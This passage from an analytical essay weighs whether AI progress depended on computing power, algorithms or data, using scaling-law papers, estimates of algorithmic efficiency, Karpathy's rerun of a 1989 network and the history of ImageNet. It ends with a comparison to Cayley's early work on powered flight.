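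Kaplan and colleagues also estimated where their own formula for compute had to fail. They recommended using most of any extra compute to train larger models and increasing the amount of text only slowly. But the amount of text limits how low the loss can go, and beyond a certain point the formula predicted a loss below that limit. They put this point at about $9 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, give or take a factor of ten, and guessed that language models might reach their best possible performance there. They thought it was "many orders of magnitude away", yet GPT-3 came within a factor of three of it the same year. Grok 4 used nearly 600 times as much compute as their estimate, but by then developers had changed how they divided compute between model size and text.

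### Splitting a fixed budget

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, asked how a developer with a fixed compute budget should divide it between model size and the amount of training text. They trained over 400 models. In one experiment they set nine budgets, trained models of many sizes on each, and plotted the final loss against size. For every budget, loss was lowest at an intermediate size. Smaller models could not learn much more from their text, and larger models used up the budget before they had trained on enough text.

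They also fitted a formula to all the results:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

The constant $E$ is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because nobody can predict every next word. The second term falls as the number of parameters $N$ grows, and the third falls as the number of training tokens $D$ grows. Compute affects the loss only indirectly, through the constraint $C \approx 6ND$. Compute-optimal training means choosing the $N$ and $D$ that give the lowest loss for a given $C$.

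For example, the table shows three ways to use a budget of $5.88 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP. It is based on the values that *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) later calculated from the same experiments: $E = 1.8172$, $A = 482.01$, $B = 2085.43$, $\alpha = 0.3478$ and $\beta = 0.3658$.

| Parameters | Tokens | Size term | Data term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 280 billion | 350 billion | 0.0503 | 0.1248 | 1.9923 |
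| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.0815 | 0.0752 | 1.9739 |
| 17.5 billion | 5.6 trillion | 0.1320 | 0.0453 | 1.9945 |

The middle choice, with 20 tokens per parameter, is best. The differences in loss are small, but to match the 70-billion-parameter model, the largest one would have to train on about 540 billion tokens, which takes 55 percent more compute.

Hoffmann and colleagues tested this by comparing a new model, Chinchilla, with DeepMind's Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and had trained on 300 billion tokens. They used about the same compute to train Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla answered 67.6 percent of the questions correctly on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, compared with 60.0 percent for Gopher. Most large models of the time had trained on roughly 300 billion tokens whatever their size, so their developers had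 been wasting compute.

The formula also predicts a smaller drop in loss from ten times the compute. If a developer multiplies Chinchilla's parameters and tokens by $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.2$ each, the loss falls from 1.974 to 1.921. This is a drop of less than 3 percent, compared with Kaplan and colleagues' 11 percent. But most of the loss is the constant $E$, which no model can remove, and the rest falls by about a third. Whether that gain is small or large depends on what the remaining errors are.

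### What later work corrected

Kaplan and colleagues recommended making models about 5.5 times larger for every tenfold increase in compute, with only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing both about 3.2 times. They attributed part of the difference to the learning-rate schedule, which controls how the steps shrink during training. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same long schedule for all their models, so short runs stopped before the steps had become small enough, and training on less text looked worse than it was. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* attributes another part to Kaplan and colleagues' parameter counts, which left out the parameters that turn tokens into numbers. These make up a large share of a small model. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) came close to Kaplan and colleagues' result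 by copying their schedule and omitting the network's last layer from the count.

Hoffmann and colleagues had made a mistake too. Their fitted formula implied about 70 tokens per parameter, although their other two methods gave about 20, the ratio used for Chinchilla itself. Besiroglu and colleagues recovered 240 data points from a published graph and found that the formula did not fit them. The fitting program had stopped too early, and the paper had rounded one exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28, which distorted the data term by about 13 percent. The paper also reported error margins so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs. The corrected formula agrees with the ratio of 20.

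That ratio minimizes only the cost of training. A company also pays every time someone uses the model, and a smaller model is cheaper to run. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) gives the example of a 7-billion-parameter model that trains on 276 billion tokens and then processes 200 billion for its users. A model with 5.4 billion parameters and 367 billion training tokens reaches the same loss with 2.6 percent less compute overall, though its training takes slightly more. The saving is larger for a popular model, so developers have good reason to train smaller models on more tokens than the ratio suggests.

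Extrapolation is a bigger problem than any of these corrections. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, found that choices in training and curve fitting can change the conclusions considerably, and that many papers omit the details needed to check them. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) fitted the standard formula to four published sets of training runs, then looked for other constants that matched the data at least as well. At 300 times the largest compute in each set, the fits' predictions of the compute needed to reach the same loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146. They deliberately looked for extreme cases, and part of the spread comes from imperfect fitting, but in an artificial example two nearly optimal fits still differed by a factor of 75.

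A different formula may predict distant runs better. *Skaling* (2026) combines features of Kaplan's and Hoffmann's formulas. In one test, its error on the most distant runs was about a sixth of the usual formula's, but in another the two did about equally well. For now, it seems safest to treat a scaling law as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) does, as "a local empirical model rather than as a universal theorem". It describes the measured range, and its predictions well beyond that range are guesses.

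### Why the historical curve cannot isolate compute

Within that range, scaling laws support a causal claim. The researchers set the compute for each model and kept the design and the source of the text the same, so they can attribute the fall in loss to the compute and the additional parameters and text it made possible. The historical curve lacks this control, because companies that bought more chips also hired more people, collected more data and adopted better methods. *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI*, a forum post, reports that at some leading companies staff numbers at least double each year and capital triples.

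When several inputs all grow exponentially, statistics can't separate their effects. If a test score rises by ten points a year while compute grows fivefold and staff doubles, one analyst could conclude that every fivefold increase in compute adds ten points, and another that every doubling of staff does. Both formulas would fit the record perfectly, and more years of the same trends wouldn't help distinguish them. Only cases in which one input changes without the others can show how much each contributes.

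Chinchilla is nearly such a case, since it did much better than Gopher with about the same compute. The comparison is imperfect because Hoffmann and colleagues also used a slightly better version of Adam and a different way of splitting text into tokens. Still, growth in compute alone doesn't explain the improvement.

More training compute helped deep learning succeed, but that success may also have increased the growth of compute by persuading companies to spend more on it. Training compute began to grow much faster at about the time deep learning started to succeed. Epoch AI attributes most of the growth since 2010 to higher spending, and few companies would have spent that much on a method with no results.

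Finally, the series contains systems that became famous or set records, so we can learn little from it about large runs that failed. It also doesn't give much weight to low-compute work that turned out to matter. OpenAI lists several examples. The experiments that introduced the Transformer used about $8 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP, roughly a nine-hundredth of OpenAI's estimate for Google's translation system of the period. The experiments that introduced Adam used less than an eighth of AlexNet's compute. Both methods later became part of the largest training runs. Without them, those runs would have needed more compute or might not have worked.

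### From lower loss to useful ability

Even a reliable law about loss is not a law about what people can do with a model. Loss is an average over all tokens, and most tokens are easy or unimportant. Suppose that one token in a thousand is the answer to a difficult question, and that a better model raises the probability of the right answer from 1 to 90 percent. This makes the model far more useful, but it lowers the average loss by only

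$$\frac{\ln 0.90 - \ln 0.01}{1000} \approx 0.0045,$$

less than a tenth of what Chinchilla would gain from ten times the compute.

Tasks with many steps can turn steady progress into a sudden jump. If a model gets each step right 90 percent of the time, it completes a 20-step task in $0.9^{20}$, or 12 percent, of attempts. At 95 percent per step it succeeds in 36 percent of attempts, and at 99 percent it succeeds in 82 percent. Someone who looks only at completed tasks would see the model go from nearly useless to fairly dependable, although its accuracy on each step rose by only nine percentage points. Kaplan and colleagues warned in 2020 that smooth improvements in loss "may hide seemingly qualitative changes in capability".

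Some abilities don't improve when the loss falls. Chinchilla predicted text better than Gopher in every category of a large text collection and scored higher in 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects. But it scored lower than Gopher in college mathematics (32 percent against 37) and econometrics (38.6 percent against 43), though some of this difference may be chance. It was also no less likely than Gopher to produce abusive text.

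The link between training compute and ability has probably weakened since then. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after the initial training, including letting a model use more computing power while it answers. They also describe abilities as "jagged", since systems solve expert-level problems but fail at some simple ones. More compute in initial training still helps, in their view, but it doesn't determine which tasks a model can do.

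### What this means for the three claims

Scaling laws are strong evidence for the necessity claim. ASCI Red, the fastest computer of 1997, would have performed about $3.4 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP in a year at its benchmark speed. By Hoffmann and colleagues' methods, the best use of that budget would have been a model with about 490 million parameters, trained on 11.5 billion tokens. Besiroglu and colleagues' formula predicts a loss of about 2.71 for this model, compared with 1.97 for Chinchilla. This calculation doesn't require risky extrapolation because the budget lies within the range of the original experiments. ASCI Red would have needed about 17,000 years to match Chinchilla's training compute.

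The comparison favors 1997 because it assumes a Transformer, all the later improvements in training, and more text than most researchers could have obtained then. LSTMs would probably have needed even more compute to reach the same loss. Somebody may still find a method that needs far less, but that would not reduce the compute that the methods of the 1990s needed.

The same formula counts against the claim that compute was sufficient. With 5 billion training tokens, the data term is about 0.59, so the loss can't fall below 2.41 however large the model is. Training repeatedly on the same text, which the formula doesn't cover, may help somewhat, but compute can't simply replace data. Scaling laws also can't show that new ideas were unnecessary, because each law applies to a method that somebody had already invented.

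The evidence on timing is weaker. Before 2010, training compute grew about as fast as computers improved, as one would expect if researchers used whatever they could afford. After that, it grew much faster than the price of computation fell. One of Epoch AI's tentative explanations is that the experiments of the early 2010s were small compared with the computing power already available, and that developers expanded them once they saw that larger ones worked. If so, cheaper computation made the growth possible, but the timing depended at least as much on when people became willing to pay for it.

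## Was it computing power alone, or also new algorithms and data?

If old methods needed only more computing power, an old method should work well on a modern computer. In 2022 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tested this by retraining Yann LeCun's 1989 digit-reading network on a laptop. Training took about 90 seconds, roughly 3,000 times faster than the original three days on a workstation. This speed let him test what else would have improved the network.

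### A 1989 network on a modern laptop

Karpathy could not repeat the experiment exactly, because the original images seem to be lost. He took digits from the later MNIST collection, shrank them to 16 by 16 pixels, and used 7,291 for training and 2,007 for testing. His copy of the network misread 4.09 percent of the test digits, compared with 5 percent in the 1989 paper. He then added later techniques one after another and separately tried a larger set of training images.

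| Version | Training images | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 method | 7,291 | 4.09% |
| With a modern loss function | 7,291 | 4.38% |
| With Adam as well | 7,291 | 3.59% |
| With shifted images as well | 7,291 | 2.19% |
| With dropout and rectified units as well | 7,291 | 1.59% |
| 1989 method, more images | 50,000 | 2.74% |
| All the changes, more images | 50,000 | 1.25% |

Karpathy found that using more computing power to train the original network for longer on the same images did not improve it much. A data-centre GPU was slower than the laptop because the network has only 9,760 parameters and adjusts them after every image, which leaves most of a large chip unused.

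The later techniques cut the error by about 60 percent. Most of the improvement came from dropout and from shifting the training images by up to a pixel in each direction, so that the network saw more varied examples. Together, the changes made training take almost four times as long, or nearly 12 days on the 1989 workstation by Karpathy's estimate. LeCun's group could have managed that, so at this scale the obstacle was not knowing what to try.

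Using more images with the 1989 method cut the error by a third, but it also took much more computing. The network went through 50,000 images 100 times, for a total of 5 million presentations, compared with about 168,000 in the original run. The workstation would have needed about three months. Adding the larger dataset to the modern techniques reduced the error from 1.59 to 1.25 percent, or only about seven fewer misread digits, which could be chance.

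Karpathy did not test a larger network, but he expected most of the remaining gains to come from one. He wrote that if he had been working in 1989, he would eventually have been stuck without a bigger computer. The 2010 experiment by Cireşan and colleagues supports his view, since their networks had over a thousand times as many parameters as his and misread only 0.35 percent of MNIST's digits. But those networks were also trained on more and sharper images, as well as distorted copies, so size was not the only difference.

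Some of the most important later inventions were of little or no use at the scale of the 1989 network. Karpathy built a miniature Transformer for images with about as many parameters, and could not get it to do as well. He also left out residual connections and batch normalisation, because they matter mainly in much larger networks.

### Counting better methods as saved compute

Compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which a better method reduces the training compute needed for the same performance. It lets researchers compare improvements in methods with improvements in hardware. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) retrained well-known image classifiers and counted the FLOP each needed to match AlexNet on ImageNet. EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, needed 44 times fewer than AlexNet because it required 22 times fewer passes through the images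 and half as much arithmetic per pass.

Hardware that doubled in efficiency every two years would have improved 11-fold over the same seven years. Better methods therefore cut the cost more than better chips would have, and together they would have made matching AlexNet's performance about $44 \times 11 = 484$ times cheaper.

The figure of 44 depends on some arbitrary choices. AlexNet was within half a percent of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 training passes, and Hernandez and Brown calculate that the gain would be 30 if its developers had stopped there. Hernandez and Brown also changed how the learning rate fell during training in the newer networks, which often raised the measured gain by a factor of two to four. The choice of target accuracy matters even more. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, the compute needed for 60 percent accuracy on the first guess halves every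 7.7 months, but for 88 percent it halves every 20 days. The 20-day figure probably reflects how recently any network reached 88 percent, because researchers do not double the efficiency of their methods every three weeks.

For language models, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used published results instead of retraining old models. They collected 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a scaling law in which each parameter and each training token counts for more the later a model appeared. If $N$ is a model's number of parameters and $Y$ its year, its effective size is

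$$N_{\text{eff}} = N\,e^{\alpha'(Y-Y_0)},$$

where $Y_0$ is a reference year and $\alpha'$ is the yearly rate of improvement. The same kind of formula applies to the training text. The best fit implied that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. Over the whole period this comes to a gain of about 22,000. Training compute grew about ten-million-fold in that time, and Ho and colleagues concluded that it had contributed more than better methods.

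Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, identified a serious weakness in this approach. The formula treats everyone's methods as equally good in any given year, but laboratories with worse methods may use more data to compensate. Data would then look less useful than it is, and the formula would attribute too much of the improvement to the passage of time. Consistent with this, the exponent that describes how loss falls with more data is about 0.37 in controlled experiments but about 0.04 in the fit by Ho and colleagues. Since the estimated rate of progress is another fitted number divided by this exponent, an exponent nine times too small makes progress look nine times too fast.

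An error of that size in a growth rate has an enormous effect on the total. If the whole rate behind the 22,000-fold gain were nine times too high, the true gain would be only

$$22{,}000^{1/9} \approx 3.$$

Whitfill treats the factor of nine as only a rough first estimate, since the two exponents could differ for other reasons. The bias could also run the other way if the laboratories with the best methods also have the most data. In his simulations, a true improvement of 45 percent a year appeared as 93 percent in one case and 16.5 percent in the other.

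### Small gains that grow with scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the inventions that could together account for the factor of 22,000. In ablation experiments on a small Transformer, they undid one improvement at a time and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss. They tested improvements to the function at the end of each unit, the method for representing word order, the rescaling of signals between layers, the learning-rate schedule and the optimiser, which is the rule for adjusting the weights. Most of these improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two.

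The savings also overlapped. If they had been independent, the individual gains, including the gain from replacing an LSTM with a Transformer, would have multiplied to 21.7. But a Transformer with all the improvements was only 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM. That is more than the total of 3 that Whitfill's correction would imply, but it is nowhere near 22,000. Gundlach and colleagues then added estimates from other papers for things they had not tested: a factor of 2 for models that use only some of their parameters on each token, 3 for better data and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. The total was still only

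$$7.9 \times 2 \times 3 \times 1.6 \approx 76,$$

which left a factor of about 290 unexplained.

Their explanation is that some gains grow with compute. They trained Transformers and LSTMs of many sizes and fitted a curve to the best results at each level of compute:

$$L - 1.9 = A\,C^{-\alpha}.$$

Here $L$ is the loss, $C$ is training compute, $A$ is a constant for each type of network, and 1.9 is their estimate of the loss that no model can avoid on this text. The exponent $\alpha$ was 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. With ten times the compute, the Transformer's avoidable loss falls by 19 percent. For the same improvement, the LSTM needs

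$$10^{0.093/0.067} \approx 24$$

times the compute. The Transformer's advantage therefore grows about 2.4-fold with every tenfold increase in its compute.

The Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at a total loss of 5.3 and 29 times as efficient at a loss of 4.4. Extending the curves to the compute of leading models in 2017, the year the Transformer was introduced, gives a ratio of about 77. By contrast, the benefit of later improvements to the Transformer stayed nearly constant as compute grew, since a version without four of the main ones had a scaling exponent of 0.089, close to the modern model's.

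The second gain that depends on scale comes from dividing compute between parameters and text as Hoffmann and colleagues recommended, instead of following Kaplan and colleagues. Gundlach and colleagues calculated this gain from the published formulas, and put it at 3.7 for the compute of a typical notable model of 2023, about $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP. At that scale, they credit the change from the LSTM to the Transformer with a gain of 352 and everything else with 2.6. The total is about 3,360. Because gains multiply, their shares make sense only on a logarithmic scale, where the two scale-dependent changes account for

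$$\frac{\ln 352 + \ln 3.7}{\ln 3{,}360} \approx 88\%.$$

The calculation uses the original constants of Hoffmann and colleagues, which Besiroglu and colleagues later corrected. With the corrected constants, the gain from a better division of compute is about 2.4 instead of 3.7. This hardly affects the conclusion, since it only attributes some of that gain to the Transformer instead.

The small size of the models is a bigger problem. The largest Transformer had 29 million parameters, and the 2023 figure comes from extending the curves to at least 10,000 times the compute used in the experiments. At a loss of 4.4, a model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 1 percent, so these were very poor language models. Gundlach and colleagues found that a 25 percent change in the difference between the two exponents would put the total anywhere from 485 to about 36,000. In Epoch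 AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho, who co-led the 2024 study, describes the method as "heroically extrapolating".

The comparison may also be biased in either direction. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and very little time on LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap. But the models read passages of only 128 tokens, and Kaplan and colleagues had found that LSTMs fall behind mainly on later tokens, so longer passages would probably have widened the gap. The finding that the gap grows with compute seems safest, because it appears within the measured range, while the figure of 3,360 is much less certain.

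### What each would have been worth alone

If the Transformer's advantage grows with compute, then it must have been small on small computers. The two curves, if extended downwards, meet at around $10^{13}$ FLOP, which would have taken a good workstation of the late 1980s about four months. This is another risky extrapolation, but it fits with Karpathy's failure to make a miniature Transformer useful. A researcher who had thought of the Transformer in 1989 would probably have tested it, found nothing special and dropped it. This gives the necessity claim support that the usual story leaves out, because slow computers can keep researchers from seeing the value of a new idea as well as from making an old one work.

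Compute without the new ideas would also have achieved much less. By the estimates of Gundlach and colleagues, an LSTM would need about 1,300 times the compute to match an early Transformer trained with $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP. That comes to

$$1{,}300 \times 1.3 \times 10^{22} \approx 1.7 \times 10^{25}\ \text{FLOP},$$

almost as much as Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. In other words, developers who had kept the 1997 design would have needed a GPT-4-sized budget to get a model that was unremarkable in 2023. For larger models the penalty would be greater.

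Even this comparison favors the old method, because the LSTM in the experiments had modern web text and a version of Adam, neither of which existed in 1997. An LSTM also reads text one step at a time, so it cannot use as many processors at once as a Transformer can, and a count of FLOP ignores this. For language models, the claim that computing power alone was enough therefore fails in practice. It may still be true in a very weak form, since these results don't rule out that an LSTM could reach the same performance with thousands of times the compute developers actually used.

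Scale-dependent gains also distort effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain from the methods in use. If developers invented nothing for several years and only trained larger Transformers, their methods would still seem to improve every year when measured against an LSTM, because the Transformer's advantage grows with scale. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the apparent improvement in such a case would be about 63 percent a year against an LSTM and zero against an ordinary Transformer. Earlier studies probably counted some of the growth in compute twice, the second time as better algorithms.

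### Newer estimates

Other recent estimates differ widely, partly because they measure different things. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of ability. It uses Meta's Llama models, which come in several sizes with the same training method, to estimate how much ability rises with compute, and attributes the rest of the improvement in leading models to better methods and data. Its central estimate is that the compute needed for a given ability falls sixfold a year. The estimate is about fourfold using only the Llama 2 models, and about twentyfold using only Llama 3.1.

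For *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Dwarkesh Podcast, September 2026), Patel and Han instead ran an experiment using one public training recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained small models with different combinations of the two and tested them on fairly easy questions. With $10^{19}$ FLOP, the newest data gave a gain of 12.0 over the oldest, while the newest recipe gave only 3.7.

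| Estimate | Basis | Yearly fall in compute needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Published results of 231 language models | about 3-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Small experiments, extrapolated to 2023 | 2.1-fold |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Combined scores on 38 tests | about 6-fold |
| Dwarkesh Podcast | Models retrained with methods and data of 2019–2025 | 1.6-fold |
| Epoch AI | Anson Ho's judgement, including later training stages | about 10-fold |

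The experiments give lower figures than the studies of published models. The published comparisons may be biased, as Whitfill suspects, or small experiments may miss gains that appear only in large models. Anson Ho's own guess in the table ranges from 2-fold to 50-fold, and he says it might change from day to day.

Patel and Han's two gains multiply to about 44, but the newest recipe and newest data together gave a gain of 1.57-fold a year, or only 15-fold over six years, barely more than the data achieved alone. Patel and Han describe the effects of data and recipes as mostly independent because adding them explains 88 percent of the variation in test scores. But independence in test scores does not mean that savings in compute can be multiplied, and Gundlach and colleagues had the same problem with their figures of 7.9 and 21.7.

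Patel and Han also warn against using their result to judge research into model design. In their view, such research mainly helped by making larger amounts of compute usable, because it stopped big training runs from becoming unstable or running out of memory. Experiments on a small model cannot show this benefit, and they may also exaggerate the value of clean data, because a small model has little capacity to waste on bad text.

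For a comparison in dollars, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post of February 2026, looks at nanochat, a small language model that matches GPT-2, OpenAI's model of 2019, on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training GPT-2 cost about \$43,000 and training nanochat cost \$73, roughly 600 times less. The post suggests a plausible breakdown:

$$6 \times 5 \times 2.5 \times 8 = 600,$$

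with 6 for cheaper hardware, 5 for better learning methods, 2.5 for more efficient use of the chips and 8 for better data. These are guesses by someone who disclaims any expertise in training language models. Still, it is hard to see how hardware could explain most of a 600-fold fall when the amount of computation that a dollar buys rose only about 30 percent a year.

The clearest test of whether computing power alone was enough is to compare models trained with similar amounts of it. Epoch AI points out that gpt-oss-20b, a model OpenAI released in 2025, took about as much training compute as GPT-3 did in 2020 but scores far higher on MMLU, an exam in 57 subjects. So something other than the amount of training compute improved a great deal in five years, though the comparison does not show whether it was the algorithms or the data.

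### Data as the missing ingredient

Many researchers suspect that the progress came mostly from data. In *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, Beren Millidge objects to using "algorithmic progress" for any improvement that more compute doesn't explain, since much of it comes from better training text. The computer vision researcher Alexei Efros makes a similar point about face recognition. According to the Heidelberg Laureate Forum's *Data Is Unreasonably Effective, and There Is Plenty of It to Explore*, face recognition began to work in the late 1990s with fairly little processing power, and three different algorithms did about equally well, which suggests that data made the difference.

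ImageNet, the image collection used to train AlexNet, is the best-known example. As a student, Fei-Fei Li had built a 9,000-image collection and noticed that vision programs did better with more varied examples. At Princeton in 2007, she set out to cover nearly every kind of object people commonly see. According to Understanding AI, she and a graduate student calculated that student helpers would need more than 18 years to choose and label the pictures. Hiring people through Amazon's marketplace cut this to two years. The finished collection had 14 million images in nearly 22,000 categories, and each image had been looked at by three people.

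Her colleagues were sceptical, and Li later recalled that "people did not believe in data" before ImageNet. Her team started an annual competition in 2010 with a smaller version of the collection, and the first two years' results seemed to prove the sceptics right. Support vector machines, an older method that draws boundaries between categories, won both years. The first winner was only slightly better than existing systems, and the second barely improved on the first. AlexNet then beat the 2011 winner by about ten percentage points.

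These two years are a natural experiment. Both the images and fast enough graphics cards were available, but the dataset did little for the methods that most competitors chose. ImageNet was therefore not sufficient either. It was probably necessary, though, since a network with 60 million parameters would have memorised a collection of 9,000 pictures. Understanding AI similarly argues that LeCun would not have had enough images for a network like AlexNet in the 1990s, even with a big enough computer.

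Language models needed a similar supply of text, which the web provided. GPT-2 learned from pages that users of the website Reddit had linked to and voted for, and the open version of that collection, which Patel and Han used, has about 9 billion tokens. At the usual 20 tokens per parameter, this is enough for a model with 450 million parameters, which takes

$$6 \times (4.5 \times 10^8) \times (9 \times 10^9) \approx 2.4 \times 10^{19}\ \text{FLOP}$$

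to train. To make the best use of GPT-3's compute, a developer would need about a trillion tokens, more than 100 times as many. Nobody had to label this text, because the next word in a document serves as the correct answer. That saved language researchers the years of work that Li's project took, but somebody still had to write it and put it online.

### Eighteen years or three

Alexander Wissner-Gross tried to show in general that data had been the obstacle. In Edge's *Datasets Over Algorithms*, written around the end of 2015, he compared the age of the algorithm behind each of six famous achievements with the age of the dataset.

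| Achievement | Algorithm | Its age in years | Dataset | Its age in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition, 1994 | Hidden Markov model | 10 | Spoken newspaper articles | 3 |
| Deep Blue beats Kasparov, 1997 | NegaScout search | 14 | 700,000 grandmaster games | 6 |
| Google's Arabic and Chinese translation, 2005 | Statistical translation | 17 | 1.8 trillion tokens from the web | 0 |
| IBM's Watson wins the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, 2011 | Mixture of experts | 20 | 8.6 million documents | 1 |
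| GoogLeNet classifies objects, 2014 | Convolutional network | 25 | ImageNet | 4 |
| DeepMind's program plays 29 Atari games, 2015 | Q-learning | 23 | A set of over 50 Atari games | 2 |

The algorithms were about 18 years old on average and the datasets less than three, so Wissner-Gross suggested that data may have been the limiting factor. Every algorithm in the list is at least seven years older than its dataset.

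He dates algorithms and datasets by different rules, which exaggerates the gap between their ages. He dates each algorithm from its earliest ancestor, though in five of the six cases the achievement used only "a variant" of it or a program built around it. But he dates datasets from their latest version, so Watson's documents count as one year old because someone had updated them the year before. GoogLeNet, for example, also used rectified units and dropout, which came into use in deep networks between 2010 and 2012. Dated from those techniques, its methods were two to four years old, about the same as its dataset.

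Wissner-Gross also chose his cases from the most publicised successes, which leaves out datasets that led to nothing. New datasets appear all the time, so a breakthrough may follow one by coincidence. Suppose a field gets a new standard dataset every six years and breakthroughs come at random. The latest dataset will then be three years old on average when a breakthrough occurs, even if datasets have no influence. His average of just under three years is what chance alone would produce in such a field. To rule out coincidence, he would have needed to show that breakthroughs come sooner after a new dataset than they would by chance.

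In some of his cases the dataset was not the real obstacle. The Atari collection is a set of games, and DeepMind's program produced its own training data by playing them. No one could have announced success on those games as a test before somebody had packaged them as one. Deep Blue owed more to search on special hardware than to its library of grandmaster games. Google gathered its translation data in the same year as its success, although much of the web had existed for longer. The company may have collected the 1.8 trillion tokens once it had the machines to process them.

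The translation case shows the main gap in the argument: Edge's table of lags, as Wissner-Gross describes it, has no entry for hardware. Deep Blue's machine was new in 1997. The graphics cards used for AlexNet were also recent, and a card fast enough had been on sale for only about three years. If he had listed the computers' ages, they would probably have been close to those of the datasets, and by the same reasoning he would have concluded that computing power was the obstacle. His comparison shows that an algorithm can exist long before something else it needs, but not which of the newer inputs was missing.

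Wissner-Gross thought that the algorithms and hardware of the time might already be enough for machines to pass standardised exams or write long creative works within a few years, if somebody trained them on the right data. Language models now do these things, and huge text collections were essential. But he underestimated what else the models would need, including the Transformer, which appeared in 2017, and vastly more training compute than AlexNet used.

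### Why data and compute are hard to separate

Researchers can compare two datasets at the same compute, as Patel and Han did, but in the history of AI, data and compute have rarely changed separately. Training on more data normally takes more computation, because the network has to process each additional token or image. Under the compute-optimal rule, the amount of text should grow with the square root of compute, so a developer with 100 times the compute needs ten times the text. When both have increased together, it makes little sense to credit the resulting progress to only one of them.

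Some techniques also belong in more than one category. The largest single improvement in Karpathy's rerun came from shifting digits by a pixel, an algorithm that creates new training data and needs extra training passes to use it. An analyst could reasonably count it as an algorithm, data or computing power.

The difficulty has grown as developers have begun to make training data with other models. In distillation, a small model learns from the answers of a larger one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of the abilities of Google's language model BERT with 3 percent of the training compute. This looks like a more than 30-fold gain in efficiency, but analysts usually count only the compute used to train the small model. Part of what they record as better data is therefore compute that was used to train the larger model.

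## Did powered flight wait for theory or for the engine?

The comparison between AI and aviation depends on the delay of about a century between the theory of powered flight and its achievement. The English baronet George Cayley worked out the principles of the aeroplane around 1800, but nobody made a controlled, powered flight until the Wright brothers did in December 1903. Ashworth, in *Scientist of the Day*, gives the usual explanation that the engines of Cayley's time were far too heavy and aircraft "had to wait until lighter engines were available", though he calls this one reason among several. The Wrights thought engine weight was hardly an obstacle by the time they started.

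### The aeroplane of 1809

Most inventors before Cayley copied birds and expected flapping wings to provide both lift and thrust. Cayley used separate parts for each. In 1799 he engraved on a silver disc a design with fixed wings for lift, a tail for control and moving vanes for thrust, according to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *Sir George Cayley*. From 1804 he tested wings on a whirling arm and flew gliders, and in 1809 and 1810 he published his results in three parts.

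In the first part, Cayley's *On Aerial Navigation*, he wrote that it was "only necessary to have a first mover", or engine, with more power for its weight than muscles have. His example was a machine that weighed 200 pounds with its pilot and had 200 square feet of wing, tilted at 6 degrees. He calculated that at 35 feet per second (24 miles per hour) a pull of 21 pounds would keep it in the air. Its lift-to-drag ratio, the upward force divided by the air resistance it must overcome, was therefore 200/21, or about 9.5. One horsepower is 550 foot-pounds per second, so the flight would take

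$$\frac{21 \times 35}{550} \approx 1.3\ \text{horsepower}.$$

Cayley thought he knew how to build the engine. He estimated that a light steam engine of one horsepower would weigh 153 to 163 pounds with coal and water for an hour. By his own figures, 1.3 horsepower holds up 200 pounds, so one horsepower holds up about 154. At best, the engine could have lifted itself, but not the wings and the pilot as well.

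Cayley seems to have missed this because he judged the power needed from a false report. He had read that a Viennese watchmaker named Degen had risen into the air by muscle power, but a balloon had carried most of Degen's weight. From the report, Cayley reasoned that an engine with the strength of six men and the weight of one could lift five more. In the March 1810 instalment, he admitted that he did not know exactly how much power birds use, so the power a flying machine would need was also uncertain.

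The calculation also left out the drag of the pilot and the frame. A real glider that Cayley described in the same paper came down at an angle of about 18 degrees. In a steady glide, the lift-to-drag ratio is one divided by the tangent of that angle, or about 3.1. At that ratio, one horsepower would have held up only 49 pounds at 35 feet per second. Monash University's *Sir George Cayley Bt.* puts his gliders' ratios between 3 and perhaps 7, and quotes the angle as 8 degrees, which would give 7. So Cayley was right that he lacked an engine, but he was much further from having one than he thought.

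### How much power level flight takes

When an aircraft flies level at a steady speed, its lift equals its weight and its thrust equals its drag. The drag is the weight $W$ divided by the lift-to-drag ratio $L/D$, and the power needed to overcome it is the drag times the speed $v$. A propeller turns only part of the engine's power into useful thrust. If that part is $\eta$, the engine has to supply

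$$P = \frac{W\,v}{(L/D)\;\eta}.$$

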